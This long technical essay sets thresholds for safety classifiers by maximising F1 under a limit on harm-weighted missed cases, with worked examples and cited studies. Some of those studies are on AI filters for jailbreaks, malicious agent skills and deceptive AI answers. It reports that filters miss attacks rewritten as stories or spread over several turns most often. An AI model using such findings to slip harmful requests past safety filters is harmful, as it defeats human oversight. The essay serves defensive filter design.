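| Test error | Miss weight 1 | Miss weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Short attack requests missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |
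| False alarms on suspicious-looking questions | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| False alarms on ordinary requests | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Changing the weight on misses also changed the ranking of methods. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, had the lowest weighted error when misses had a weight of 5 but the eighth lowest when they had a weight of 1, although its own decisions were the same. At a weight of 1, a probe that missed 92% of the attacks buried in very long prompts ranked third.

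The team raised the weight because the first results had "extremely high false negative rates". In effect, they applied an unstated ceiling on misses. They had also tried hard cutoffs on false-alarm rates but found the metric confusing, because a tiny change in a rate could make the score jump. A limit on H has the same drawback. If the limit is 15%, a threshold with an H of 14.9% passes and one with 15.1% fails, though the two are practically alike.

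### Four ways to set the limit

#### From a loss ratio and prior odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a standard of evidence from two judgements. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to allow the release of a model that produced no harmful output in testing. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. Release is the cheaper choice if the odds after the test are at most 1/L. The clean result must therefore multiply the odds by no more than

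1/(L × O)

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the starting odds are even, the threshold is 0.01. Reaching it takes 915 harmless answers if an unsafe model would give a harmful answer to 1% of prompts and an acceptable model would do so for 0.5%. If both rates are ten times lower, it takes 9,204.

Kaur's figure is a bar for evidence about a whole model, but similar algebra gives a limit for a filter. Let P and N be the numbers of positives and negatives, f the false-alarm rate and L̄ the average cost of a missed positive, counted in false alarms. The weights in H are now proportional to these costs. Letting the unflagged cases through costs H × P × L̄. Flagging them all instead would cost one false alarm for each harmless case among them, or N × (1 − f). Letting them through is the cheaper choice only if

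H ≤ (1 − f) / (L̄ × P/N)

where P/N is the prior odds. Filter A leaves 9,600 harmless messages unflagged, and there are 100 harmful ones. If the average harmful message does as much damage as 2,000 false alarms, the limit is 4.8% and filter A fails. If it does as much as 500, the limit is 19.2% and filter A passes. Below 96, the limit exceeds 100% and rules nothing out.

This method makes the assumptions behind a limit visible, but the limit is only as certain as the loss ratio. A tenfold range in that ratio, like the one for syphilis, becomes a tenfold range in α. The condition is also weak, because it compares the filter only with flagging everything. An operator confident enough in the losses to use this method could apply the cost-based rule directly.

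#### From the present process

An operator can also measure H for the current method, such as a team of moderators or an older filter, and require the new classifier's H to be no higher. Setting the limit this way requires no estimate of losses beyond the severity weights and is easy to explain to the people affected.

The present process may be hard to measure, however. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) measures the harm that AI adds to cybercrime against a baseline without AI. It puts that baseline at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth as much. A moderation team could likewise understate its miss rate if it counted only the misses that users complained about. A fairer test would give the moderators and the classifier the same messages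 and score both against someone else's labels, because moderators scored against their own decisions will appear to have missed nothing.

Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a standard for safety-critical systems, at least in defence. They argue that AI systems fail differently from humans and less predictably. The objection is also relevant to filters. A sender can't count on getting a threat past ten moderators who each miss a different 5%, but if one classifier misses the same 5% every time, a sender who finds a wording that works can keep using it. On a fixed sample, H is the same in both cases. Setting the limit to match the present process also carries over that process's faults, which may be why the operator wanted a new one.

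#### From a rule or an expert's stipulation

Anterola and colleagues note that statutes in California and New York define catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Starr recommended an upper bound for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, arguing that people already accept that much risk in ordinary life. Neither figure is a miss rate for a classifier, and few rules set one.

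In research, the researchers usually pick the limit themselves. In *ToxiFusion*, Ayyoubi, Khosravi and Khosravi (2026) built a classifier that predicts whether a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, is toxic. They tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and excluded every one with a cross-validated sensitivity (recall) below 0.88 on the training data. From the rest, they chose the threshold with the highest Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between predictions and labels using all four cells of the confusion matrix. Apart from using that coefficient to make the final choice, this is the limit-first procedure with equal weights and an α of 0.12.

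The stated purpose was to avoid a threshold that scored well overall by missing toxic peptides. The researchers say that 0.88 is not a clinically validated safety threshold, and they also tried other values:

| Minimum sensitivity | Threshold | Sensitivity reached | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84, 0.86 or 0.88 | 0.400 | 0.896 | 0.890 |
| 0.90 | 0.380 | 0.902 | 0.882 |
| 0.92 | 0.295 | 0.921 | 0.833 |

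Specificity is the share of harmless peptides that the classifier leaves unflagged. The three loosest limits all gave the same threshold, so requiring 0.88 instead of 0.84 made no difference. Raising the requirement to 0.90 reduced specificity only slightly. Raising it to 0.92 reduced specificity by another five points, and at that point someone has to decide how much a missed toxic peptide matters.

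A classifier that meets a stipulated limit on development data may also fail to meet it on other data. On a separate test set, the classifier caught 78 of 100 toxic peptides, below the required 88%. On an outside set, with peptides from the training data removed, it caught 131 of 144, or 91%. Ayyoubi and colleagues state that their requirement applied only to the training data. The size of the labelled sample also restricts how small a limit anyone can verify.

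#### From review capacity

In many systems, each flag takes up limited resources, such as hospital beds or moderators' time. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, studied thresholds under a hard cap on the share of cases flagged. Their method first finds the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the difference in recall between social groups. It then finds the lowest threshold that keeps flags within the cap, and uses the higher of the two thresholds.

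The experiments covered 9,000 configurations, with different models and weights, on data about income, criminal reoffending and diabetes. With a cap of 25%, capacity decided the threshold in 80.8% of them.

| Share of cases that staff can handle | Capacity decided the threshold | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.7% | 0.255 |
| 25% | 80.8% | 0.425 |
| 40% | 42.1% | 0.682 |

In a separate analysis at the 25% cap, capacity determined the threshold in 32.2% of cases when the weight on misses was 0.5, and in all cases when it was 3 or more, so raising the weight further had no effect. Without a cap, the method caught at least 98% of positives by flagging 99% of all cases. Capacity therefore dominated partly because the weights favoured flagging nearly everything. Where harmful cases are rare, a team able to review a quarter of all traffic would seldom reach its cap, while a team able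 to review only one message in 10,000 often would.

A limit on H can require a lower threshold than review capacity allows. If staff can handle only the flags at τ = 0.6 or above, and H is within the limit only at 0.4 or below, no threshold satisfies both. The operator can then hire more reviewers, find a better classifier or accept more harm. Setting α to the value of H at the capacity threshold means accepting more harm. That value is a reasonable description of what the organisation can handle, but it doesn't show whether the harm is acceptable. In the experiments with a 25% cap, the classifiers missed more than half the positives on average.

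### Who may set acceptable harm

The people who build a classifier often also set its limit on harm-weighted errors, because nobody else has. The same is true of the most powerful AI models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most thresholds for AI-related cyber risk are in AI companies' own safety frameworks. These thresholds apply to a model's abilities rather than a classifier's score, but they also reflect a decision about how much harm to tolerate.

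Khlaaf and West argue that this decision belongs to the public. They follow Starr's view that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, and elected representatives and regulators decide how much of it to accept. In their account, AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over that decision and justified weaker standards by citing an arms race with China and speculative dangers. The companies also stand to gain from deployment, so they have a reason to accept more harm than the people exposed to it would.

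Anterola and colleagues agree with part of the complaint. They describe the companies' thresholds as ad hoc, thinly justified and hard for outsiders to check. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks is based on additional expected harm, while OpenAI's are based on what a model can do, so the same model could cross one and not the other. They fear that companies will drift toward the weakest standard. They propose a common minimum standard, measured in expected harm, which auditors could check and any company could exceed.

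The disagreement is about how much a calculation can settle. Calculating expected harm can show that one limit would allow ten times as many deaths as another, but it can't show how many deaths are acceptable. Anterola and colleagues seem to grant this, since they say their cyber model doesn't determine release decisions. The harder question for Khlaaf and West is what to do before any public body has decided. A filter that is already running has a threshold that lets some harm through, whether or not anyone has approved the amount.

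In ordinary moderation, a legislature could set the largest acceptable miss rate for content such as credible threats to kill and require operators to publish their results, though it will not set the cutoff for insults on a hobby forum. The operator would still choose the threshold within that limit. Severity weights need outside judgement as much as the limit does, because an operator could otherwise bring a filter under a fixed α by lowering the weight on extreme cases, without catching any more messages.

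### Whether numerical weights are false precision

The weights of 1, 3 and 9 are judgements, since nobody has measured whether an extreme message is nine times as bad as a mild one. An H of 9.6% can therefore seem more exact than the judgements behind it. Some researchers decline to give a number for this reason. Anterola and colleagues call their figures for cyber risk illustrative, and for biological risk they conclude that there is too little evidence to support a numerical limit.

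An error rate without explicit harm weights still has implicit ones. The plain miss rate gives a mild insult and a plan for a killing the same weight, which hardly anyone would defend as a judgement about harm. F1 does the same, and also penalises false alarms. Some weights are therefore unavoidable, but that is no reason to choose 1, 3 and 9 over 1, 10 and 100. An operator who distrusts all such ratios can instead set a separate limit for each severity class, but this requires enough labelled examples in every class.

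A decision can often be made without knowing the weights precisely. Suppose each tier in the example is r times as bad as the one below, so the weights are 1, r and r². Filter A's missed weight is then 20 + r, and filter B's is 4 + 3r + 5r². The two are equal when r is 1.6, and filter B's is larger when r is higher. Anyone who thinks each tier is at least twice as bad as the one below can therefore prefer filter A on missed harm without deciding whether r is 3 or 10.

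| Weights | H, filter A | H, filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 21.0% | 12.0% |
| 1, 2, 4 | 13.8% | 18.8% |
| 1, 3, 9 | 9.6% | 24.2% |
| 1, 10, 100 | 2.2% | 39.3% |

Whether a filter passes also depends on the limit, α. Under weights of 1, 2 and 4, both filters pass when α is 20%, only filter A passes at 15%, and neither passes at 10%.

For this reason, operators should report H over a range of weights and limits wide enough to include the values people disagree about. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which evaluates AI systems that judge whether cancer therapies suit a patient's tumour, combines several error measures into one safety score. The heaviest weight, 0.30, is on approving an unsupported therapy, and the next heaviest weights are 0.20. The ranking of systems stayed the same when each weight moved by 0.05 in either direction. But in that test the heaviest weight was only about 1.1 to 2.1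 times either of the next heaviest, so the test doesn't cover the case where approving an unsupported therapy is ten times as bad as the other errors.

*Strength Is Not Value* (2026), a study of methods for finding errors in databases, used a wider range. It varied the weight of a miss from a tenth of the weight of a false alarm to ten times it, and described these values as a sensitivity check, not as estimates of real harm. The size of the losses changed, but the conclusions about which methods ranked candidates well did not. Such stability does not always hold, since a fivefold change in one weight was enough to reorder the methods in the case of the Gemini probes.

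Operators should also fix their main weights and limit before they see the results, because afterwards they could easily choose a combination that favours the classifier they prefer. They should publish the number of positives and misses in each severity tier along with H, so that readers who reject the weights can recalculate H with different ones.

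## Maximising F1 within the limit

With the weights and the limit settled, the operator still has to pick one threshold from those that satisfy the limit. The rule is to take the one with the highest F1 on labelled validation data:

maximise F1(τ) subject to H(τ) ≤ α

The thresholds that satisfy the limit form the feasible set, and the operator compares F1 only among these. A threshold with H even slightly above α is excluded, however high its F1. If the operator instead combined F1 and H into a single score, a large enough gain in F1 could offset missed harm.

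### The search, step by step

1. Fix the severity weights, the limit α and a rule for breaking ties.
2. Run the classifier on the labelled validation cases and sort them by score, highest first.
3. Go down the list, treating each distinct score in turn as the threshold, and calculate F1 and H there.
4. Discard every threshold with an H above α.
5. Keep the threshold with the highest F1 among the rest, applying the tie rule if necessary.
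6. Freeze that threshold and test it once on labelled cases that played no part in choosing it.

One pass through the sorted list is enough, because each case changes only a few running totals. A positive adds one to the true positives and subtracts its weight from the total for missed positives, and a negative adds one to the false positives. Cases with the same score have to enter the totals together, since no threshold can separate them.

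Neither F1 nor H changes as the threshold moves between two neighbouring scores, so only the distinct scores are worth trying as thresholds. *RUBRIC* (2026), a study of classification with unbalanced classes, proves this for F1, provided that the list also includes the two ends of the scale. The lower end matters for safety because a threshold equal to the lowest validation score flags the whole validation set but would miss a new case that scored lower. A fixed grid, such as every multiple of 0.05, is easier to report but can skip the best feasible threshold.

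Thresholds can tie because different mixes of errors can give the same F1. With 100 positives, catching 60 with no false alarms and catching 75 with 25 false alarms both give 0.75. A safety filter would sensibly take the threshold with the lower H. *CrisisFake* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-generated posts about disasters, instead takes the first candidate in the order that its software returns. When versions of their peptide classifier tied on the main score, Ayyoubi and colleagues ranked them first by specificity, which favours fewer false alarms. The operator has to choose a rule before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards would be one more way to favour a convenient threshold.

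The last step, testing the threshold, is the easiest to get wrong. In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) built a filter for malicious "skills", the instruction files that AI agents load to carry out tasks. They froze the model, calibration and threshold before scoring any test file. If H exceeds α on the test data, the threshold has failed. An operator who then lowers τ until it passes has used the test data as a second validation set, and needs fresh labelled cases to check the new threshold.

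### A worked example

This example uses an invented validation set of 1,000 messages. Twenty are severe positives with a weight of 10 each, 80 are mild positives with a weight of 1 each, and 900 are harmless. The positives' weights add up to 280. To keep the table short, the search covers only five thresholds and the option of flagging everything.

| τ | Severe caught, of 20 | Mild caught, of 80 | False alarms | F1 | H |
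|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 32 | 5 | 0.552 | 0.600 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 60 | 18 | 0.758 | 0.357 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 68 | 38 | 0.745 | 0.257 |
| 0.3 | 18 | 73 | 90 | 0.648 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 78 | 300 | 0.394 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 900 | 0.182 | 0 |

At τ = 0.7, for example, the filter misses 8 severe and 20 mild messages, with a combined weight of 100, so H is 100/280, or 0.357.

F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.7. A harm-weighted error limit of 0.10 excludes 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and 0.3 has the highest F1 of the remaining thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 lets the filter catch 6 more severe messages and 13 more mild ones, but it also adds 72 false alarms and reduces F1 by 0.11.

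Other limits give other thresholds:

| Limit α | Threshold chosen | Severe missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 or more | 0.7 | 8 | 18 |
| 0.26 to 0.35 | 0.5 | 6 | 38 |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.3 | 2 | 90 |
| 0.01 to 0.09 | 0.1 | 0 | 300 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches 10 more positives, two of them severe, and adds only 20 false alarms. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 catches seven more, again including two severe ones, but adds 210 false alarms.

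Severity weights can change the chosen threshold even when the limit stays the same. At τ = 0.5, the plain miss rate is 18%, which is within a limit of 0.20 on plain misses, although the filter lets through 6 of the 20 severe messages. H exceeds the same limit at 0.5, so the choice becomes 0.3. The weights also determine how many more errors the limit allows at the chosen threshold. A limit of 0.10 allows a missed weight of 28, and the missed weight at τ = 0.3 is 27, so the filter could miss one more mild message but not one more severe one.

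### When the limit binds

A limit binds when it excludes the threshold that maximises F1 overall. In the example, this happens at any α below 0.357. At a higher α, maximising F1 gives the same threshold with or without the limit, which then serves only as a check.

In *SESR-Eval* (2025), language models rated how relevant each title and abstract was to a literature review, and F1 peaked at a cutoff in the middle of the rating scale. The paper suggests that a useful tool should have recall above 0.95, because a researcher can discard an irrelevant paper more easily than recover a missed one. Recall falls as the cutoff rises, so a minimum this high tends to force the cutoff below the F1 peak. The paper also suggests a precision of about 0.50, which the models reached only at the highest cutoffs, where recall was lowest.

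When the limit binds, F1 has little effect on the choice of threshold. H never rises as the threshold falls, so the feasible set contains every threshold up to some highest value. If F1 declines steadily below its peak, that highest value is the best feasible threshold, and the operator could find it without calculating F1. Real F1 curves are jagged, though. If the next message below τ = 0.3 in the example were a positive, flagging it too would raise F1 from 0.648 to 0.652, so the search would choose a slightly lower threshold than the limit requires.

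When the limit is slack, F1 alone determines the threshold, and F1 doesn't account for severity. The operator knows only that the missed harm is tolerable. Another threshold within the limit might prevent much more harm with a few extra false alarms, as happens when the threshold moves from 0.7 to 0.5 if α is 0.40.

Satisfying the limit isn't evidence of a good classifier. If a classifier gives every input the same score, the threshold that maximises F1 flags everything. This leaves no misses, so it satisfies any limit on them.

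### Flagging everything always satisfies the limit

A classifier that flags every input misses nothing, so H is 0 and any α can be met. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) aims for a miss rate so low that even one missed case is unlikely, but it rules out flagging everything as "not of interest" and also minimises false alarms. In a hospital study of patient referrals, *Enhancing tertiary cardiology triage with vectorcardiographic features*, the designers wanted to catch every positive case but settled for a sensitivity of 90%, because a target of 100% would have lowered the threshold enough to flag all patients and overload the health system.

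Zero-shot classifiers are especially prone to this because many of them give coarse scores. Huang and colleagues asked several language models for the probability that a skill was malicious. The models used only 13 to 60 distinct values, so many skills shared a score and the threshold could move only in large jumps. GPT-5.5, prompted without examples, ranked a malicious skill above a harmless one 95% of the time, but at 99% recall it flagged 91% of the harmless skills. At 95.6% recall it flagged 35%, so allowing about three more misses per hundred attacks removed more than half of the false alarms. A small model that the team trained for the task gave finer scores and reached 99% recall while flagging 23% of the harmless skills.

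F1 can be high even when a cutoff flags nearly everything. The test set contained 1,500 malicious skills and 447 harmless ones. Calculated from the published rates, GPT-5.5's F1 was 0.84 at the default cutoff of 0.5 and 0.88 at the cutoff for 99% recall, which flagged nearly everything. If only one skill in 100 were malicious, the same error rates would give an F1 of 0.60 at the default cutoff and 0.02 at 99% recall. An operator should therefore calculate F1 on a sample with a realistic share of harmless cases, or reweight the sample to match.

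Another safeguard is to compare the chosen threshold with flagging everything. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) does this for a zero-shot detector of alignment failures, such as deceptive answers from an AI system. Fitting the F1 threshold to ten labelled examples raised the detector's median F1 on 31 benchmarks from 0.71 to 0.79. But the method failed on four benchmarks where 70% to 94% of the cases were positive. Flagging everything already gave an F1 between 0.82 and 0.97 on those, so tuning the threshold could improve F1 only slightly.

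An operator can add a second limit, on false alarms, but there may then be no threshold that meets both. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* tested systems that triage messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The study's benchmark for working without a physician was a sensitivity and a specificity of at least 0.80. None of the six models with calibrated probabilities reached both at any threshold, and the best balance was about 0.59 on each. Searching more thresholds can't fix this, because the models don't separate the messages that should be flagged from the rest well enough. *CrisisFake* reports a threshold as undefined when no candidate meets its limit, which is more useful than returning the nearest miss without warning.

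### Neyman–Pearson classification

In the 1930s, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed hypothesis tests that cap the probability of one error and minimise that of the other. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* describes the best test as the one most likely to detect a signal while keeping the probability of a false alarm at or below α. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this test divides the probability of the observation if the signal is present by its probability if the signal is absent, and reports a signal when the ratio exceeds a cutoff.

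Neyman–Pearson classification applies the same idea to a classifier, and the designer can limit either error rate. For a safety filter, this means minimising the false-alarm rate while keeping the miss rate within a limit. *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021) dates its use in classification to two papers from 2002 and 2005. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, traces the approach in statistics to 1950 and describes it as normal clinical practice. Doctors fix a test's sensitivity and compare specificities because some harms, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to quantify.

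The method doesn't require probabilities. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) applies it to any score, calibrated or not, for which a higher value means that a positive is more likely. Zero-shot scores meet this condition, at least roughly. The paper also shows that when a threshold just meets the limit on a sample, its errors exceed the limit on the whole population about half the time, and it adds a correction based on the ranking of the scores.

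In some versions of the problem, the model can change as well as the threshold. *Implicit Rate-Constrained Optimization of Non-decomposable Objectives* (Kumar, Narasimhan and Cotter, 2021) describes how to train a model to do well on one measure while meeting a limit on another, for example to have the highest precision at a fixed recall. The user of a zero-shot classifier leaves the model as it is and adjusts only the threshold.

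Neyman–Pearson classification and the F1 search usually choose the same threshold when the limit binds. In the example, a limit of 0.10 on H leaves thresholds of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and τ = 0.3 has both the fewest false alarms and the highest F1. The two methods can choose different thresholds when the limit is slack. With a limit of 0.65, Neyman–Pearson picks 0.9, which has only 5 false alarms but misses 60 of the 100 positives, while the F1 search picks 0.7 and misses 28. A carelessly chosen limit does more damage under Neyman–Pearson because that method uses its full allowance for misses, whereas the F1 search keeps catching positives as long as they raise F1.

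### A single weighted cost

The other established method is the cost-based rule, which minimises the total cost of errors. *SecureBank* (2025), a proposed security design for banks, counts a missed fraud as 50 false alarms and tries every distinct validation score as the threshold. It presents this ratio as an assumption of the experiment, not an estimate of what fraud costs banks. The threshold with the lowest total cost, 684, caught 85 frauds, missed 13 and raised 34 false alarms. Even with misses weighted 50 to 1, the filter let through 13% of the frauds. A bank that could accept no more than 5% would have to check the miss rate separately, because the rule doesn't limit it.

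The choice of threshold also depends on the ratio. In the worked example, with all misses weighted equally, a ratio of 50 gives a threshold of 0.1 and 300 false alarms, while a ratio of 10 gives a threshold of 0.3 and 90 false alarms.

| Method | What the operator specifies | Threshold in the example |
|---|---|---|
| F1 alone | Nothing about harm | 0.7 |
| Neyman–Pearson | A limit on one error rate, here 0.10 on plain misses | 0.3 |
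| Single cost | The price of a miss in false alarms, here 50 | 0.1 |
| Single cost | The price of a miss in false alarms, here 10 | 0.3 |
| F1 within a limit on H | Severity weights and a limit, here 0.10 | 0.3 |

Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, compare the cost-based and Neyman–Pearson methods and find that each has a practical weakness. The cost-based rule needs a weight for each type of error. Experts often can't supply these weights, and Feng and colleagues consider it sometimes "difficult or immoral" to assign them. One workaround is to weight the errors by how rare each class is, which replaces a judgement about harm with the class frequencies in the sample. A Neyman–Pearson threshold needs no such weights, but it depends on how the scores are distributed, so the operator has to estimate the threshold from labelled cases.

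The limit on H lies between the two, because the operator has to compare missed cases with each other, such as a severe threat with a mild one, but doesn't have to say how many false alarms a missed threat is worth. The limit still implies a range of answers. In the example, minimising the weighted sum of missed threats and false alarms, with the same severity weights, gives a threshold of 0.3 if a false alarm is between about 0.12 and 0.87 times as bad as a missed mild message. An operator who finds that range absurd has a reason to reconsider α. An operator who can confidently say how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed threat doesn't need F1, and can instead minimise the weighted sum among the thresholds that satisfy the limit.

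### The closest published case

The closest published match to the full procedure is *A cost-sensitive random forest framework for ARP spoofing detection* (Singhal and Kumar, 2026), which presents an attack detector for hospital networks. In ARP spoofing, an intruder on a local network poses as another device to intercept its traffic. Between medical devices, an undetected attack can do far more damage than a false alarm. The detector is a random forest, a set of 300 decision trees that vote, trained on 243,405 labelled records of network traffic from a test bed of real and simulated medical devices.

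Singhal and Kumar chose the threshold that maximised F1 while keeping the miss rate at or below 0.5%. They tried 18 candidates from 0.05 to 0.90 on a separate validation set, selected 0.35, and applied it once to unseen test data. The detector missed 40 of 23,390 attacks (0.17%) and raised 12 false alarms on 28,768 harmless records. Its F1 was 0.9989.

The limit probably didn't change the choice of threshold, although the published results don't show whether it did. It would have allowed about 117 misses on the test set, almost three times as many as occurred. Singhal and Kumar also report that performance hardly changed for thresholds between 0.35 and 0.50. The limit would have excluded the next candidate, 0.40, only if the miss rate had roughly tripled in a single step. The study demonstrates the procedure on a very accurate classifier, for which almost any sensible threshold would have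 met the limit.

On a second dataset, of ordinary office-type network traffic, the same method had a miss rate of 0.86%, which is above the limit, although the paper describes the performance as stable. F1 was still about 0.99, so a reader who looked only at F1 would not have noticed the breach.

Unlike the full procedure, the study uses a classifier trained on labelled examples of the attack. It also limits misses without weighting them by harm, so a missed attack on an infusion pump counts the same as one on a room thermometer.

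Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, limit false alarms instead of misses. They evaluate their own detector of attacks on language models by maximising F1 subject to a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. They call the 1% a deployment choice, set near the rate at which users reportedly begin to ignore or bypass a detector. An operator can meet this limit by flagging nothing, so it does not bound missed attacks. Before applying the 1% limit, Goehausen and Sousa chose a threshold by F1 alone in each of five rounds of training. The thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, but F1 on held-out data stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. This suggests that when F1 varies so little with the threshold, a limit on misses can determine the choice while barely lowering F1.

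In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) prompted language models, both zero-shot and with examples, to predict which students would score above the cutoff on a depression questionnaire. Besides the default threshold of 0.5, they tested thresholds set to reach a fixed sensitivity or a fixed specificity. They chose these thresholds on 391 students, 64 of them positive, without using the results of the students they later tested. Fixing the sensitivity is close to Neyman–Pearson classification with every missed student weighted equally.

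*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) sets a limit on missed attacks for a language model that decides whether to block a user's request. The model answers only "block" or "pass", so there is no score to threshold, and the operator chooses among prompts instead. The paper measures usefulness as the share of harmless requests that pass, and it weights all missed attacks equally, regardless of the harm they could have caused.

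No published study appears to combine a zero-shot score, severity weights, a limit on missed harm and a search for the best F1. The F1 search comes from ordinary practice, the limit from Neyman–Pearson classification and the severity weights from cost-sensitive learning. Singhal and Kumar's detector shows that the F1 search and the limit work together on a trained model. Nobody seems to have measured how often a harm-weighted limit would rule out the threshold with the best F1 for zero-shot classifiers, whose scores are coarser and whose errors are far more frequent.

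## Why the method relies on monotonicity

H is a monotone risk, meaning that it never rises as the threshold falls. If one threshold keeps H at or below α, every lower threshold does too, which makes it simple to discard the thresholds that exceed α. Many other error measures are not monotone, and for those the same search can choose a threshold that exceeds the limit on new data.

For H to be monotone, lowering the threshold must add flags and never remove any. Monotonicity does not require that a higher score mean a higher chance of harm, or that severe cases score at least as high as mild ones, although people often confuse it with these stronger claims.

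### Three separate assumptions

#### Lowering the threshold only adds flags

Take two thresholds, τ′ and τ, with τ′ the lower. Any case that scores below τ′ also scores below τ, so the positives missed at τ′ are a subset of those missed at τ:

{i : s(x_i) < τ′} ⊆ {i : s(x_i) < τ}

The missed weight at τ′ is a sum over the smaller set, and no weight is negative, so it is at most the missed weight at τ. H divides both sums by the same number, the total weight of all positives, so H(τ′) ≤ H(τ).

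The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the scores. H would be monotone even for a worthless filter, such as one whose model gave all 900 harmless messages in the worked example higher scores than any of the 100 harmful ones. As the threshold fell, H would stay at 1 until the filter had flagged every harmless message, and would then drop to 0 as it flagged the harmful ones.

The proof requires each case's score to stay fixed while τ moves. If an operator also rewrites the prompt, the scores change and H can rise even though τ has fallen.

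The method also counts every flagged harmful message as caught, but in a full moderation system, moderators may overlook some of them. At τ = 0.3, the worked example sends 181 messages to moderators. If they confirm every harmful one, H is 0.096. At τ = 0.1, they receive 398 messages. If the extra load makes them overlook a tenth of the flagged harm weight, the system misses about 30 of the total weight of 280, and its H rises to 0.106. This exceeds a limit of 0.10, although the classifier's own H is 0.007.

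#### Higher scores mean a higher chance of harm

A single threshold is a sensible rule when the share of positives rises with the score. But suppose coded threats cluster around a score of 0.2, and messages between 0.3 and 0.5 are nearly all harmless. A better rule would flag the cluster and skip the harmless band, which no single threshold can do. Even in this case, H never rises as τ falls.

Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models*, prove a similar result for a pair of language models. A cheap model answers each question, and the system passes the question to an expensive model when the cheap one's confidence is below a threshold θ. If the expensive model is always right, the expected error is

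g(θ) = ∫ from θ to 1 of e(c) f(c) dc

where f(c) is the density of questions at confidence c and e(c) is the cheap model's error rate there. Raising θ removes part of an integral that is nowhere negative, so the error can't rise. The function e can have any shape, even one where the cheap model errs most when it is most confident. Since using the expensive model more often costs more, the best θ is the lowest one that meets the error limit.

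#### Severe cases score at least as high as mild ones

A zero-shot score reflects how well a case fits a category, not how much harm it would do, so a calmly worded plan for an attack can score below a crude insult. In the worked example, at τ = 0.7, the filter catches 75% of the mild messages but only 60% of the severe ones.

If every severe case scored at least as high as every mild one, the filter would always miss the least serious cases first. H could then never exceed the plain miss rate, so a limit on plain misses would also limit H to the same value. This doesn't always hold, as in the worked example, where the plain miss rate at τ = 0.7 is 0.28 but H is 0.36. H remains monotone when severe cases score low, but the operator has to set a lower threshold to catch them and accept more false alarms as a result.

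### One boundary is enough

Because H is monotone, the feasible set has a single boundary. To find it, the operator sorts the positives from lowest score to highest and adds their weights until the next one would take the sum above α times the total. The score of that next positive is the highest feasible threshold, provided that positives with equal scores are added as a group. The calculation doesn't use harmless cases.

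*MultiRisk* (2025) uses the same property to meet several limits with several thresholds. Its basic algorithm sets the thresholds one at a time, moving each to the point where the measured risk crosses its limit. An operator can also find a threshold by repeatedly halving the range of candidates, which takes about ten checks for 1,000 candidates.

Monotonicity saves little computation for H. Its more important benefit is that every threshold below a safe boundary is also safe. Suppose the true H at the boundary, over all future messages of the same kind, is within α. The F1 search then picks a threshold at or below the boundary. If the sample is small, that threshold may be a poor choice and make the filter less useful, but its true H is still within α. An operator who lowers the threshold further during an emergency doesn't need to check H again. The boundary itself comes from a sample,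 so the operator still has to allow for sampling error there.

Finding the feasible set is easier than finding the best threshold inside it, because F1 can have more than one peak. It has a single peak if the share of positives among messages at each score never rises as the score falls. F1 starts to fall when lowering the threshold adds a slice of messages whose share of positives is below half the current F1. Adding that slice moves F1/2 down towards the slice's share, but not below it. The next slice's share is no higher, so F1 can't rise again.

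Scores with a cluster of threats near the bottom don't meet this condition. Here is an invented batch with 100 harmful messages of equal weight:

| Messages flagged | Harmful messages caught | Miss rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 50% | 0.63 |
| 160 | 60 | 40% | 0.46 |
| 210 | 95 | 5% | 0.61 |

With a limit of 45%, the highest feasible threshold of the three flags 160 messages and has an F1 of 0.46. An operator who stopped there would overlook the lower threshold, which misses far less and has an F1 of 0.61. The F1 search should therefore cover every feasible threshold.

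### Error measures that can rise

A total that charges for false alarms is not monotone. Suppose each false alarm in the worked example costs 0.2, on the scale where a missed mild message costs 1 and a missed severe one costs 10:

| τ | Missed weight | Cost of false alarms | Total harm per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 168 | 1 | 169 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 3.6 | 103.6 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 7.6 | 79.6 |
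| 0.3 | 27 | 18 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 60 | 62 |

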